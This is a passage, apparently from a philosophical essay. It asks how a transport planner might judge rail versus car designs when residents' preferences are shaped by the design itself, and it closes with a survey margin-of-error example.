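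She could exclude that baseline by arguing that its residents have merely stopped wanting what they could not have. This seems right, but it relies on a test for objectionable influence, and such tests are disputed. Or she could exclude the wants that any design would produce in its own favour. That would rule out the one-bus residents, but it would also discard whatever people learn by living with a good railway.

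When the method yields no verdict, the planner still has to build something, and she might reasonably prefer the design that would be easier to undo, or lay out streets that could take trams later. Even a favourable verdict can be hard to establish. If 52% of a random sample of 1,000 people supported rail, the margin of error would be about 3 points either way, so the survey could not rule out a small majority for cars.
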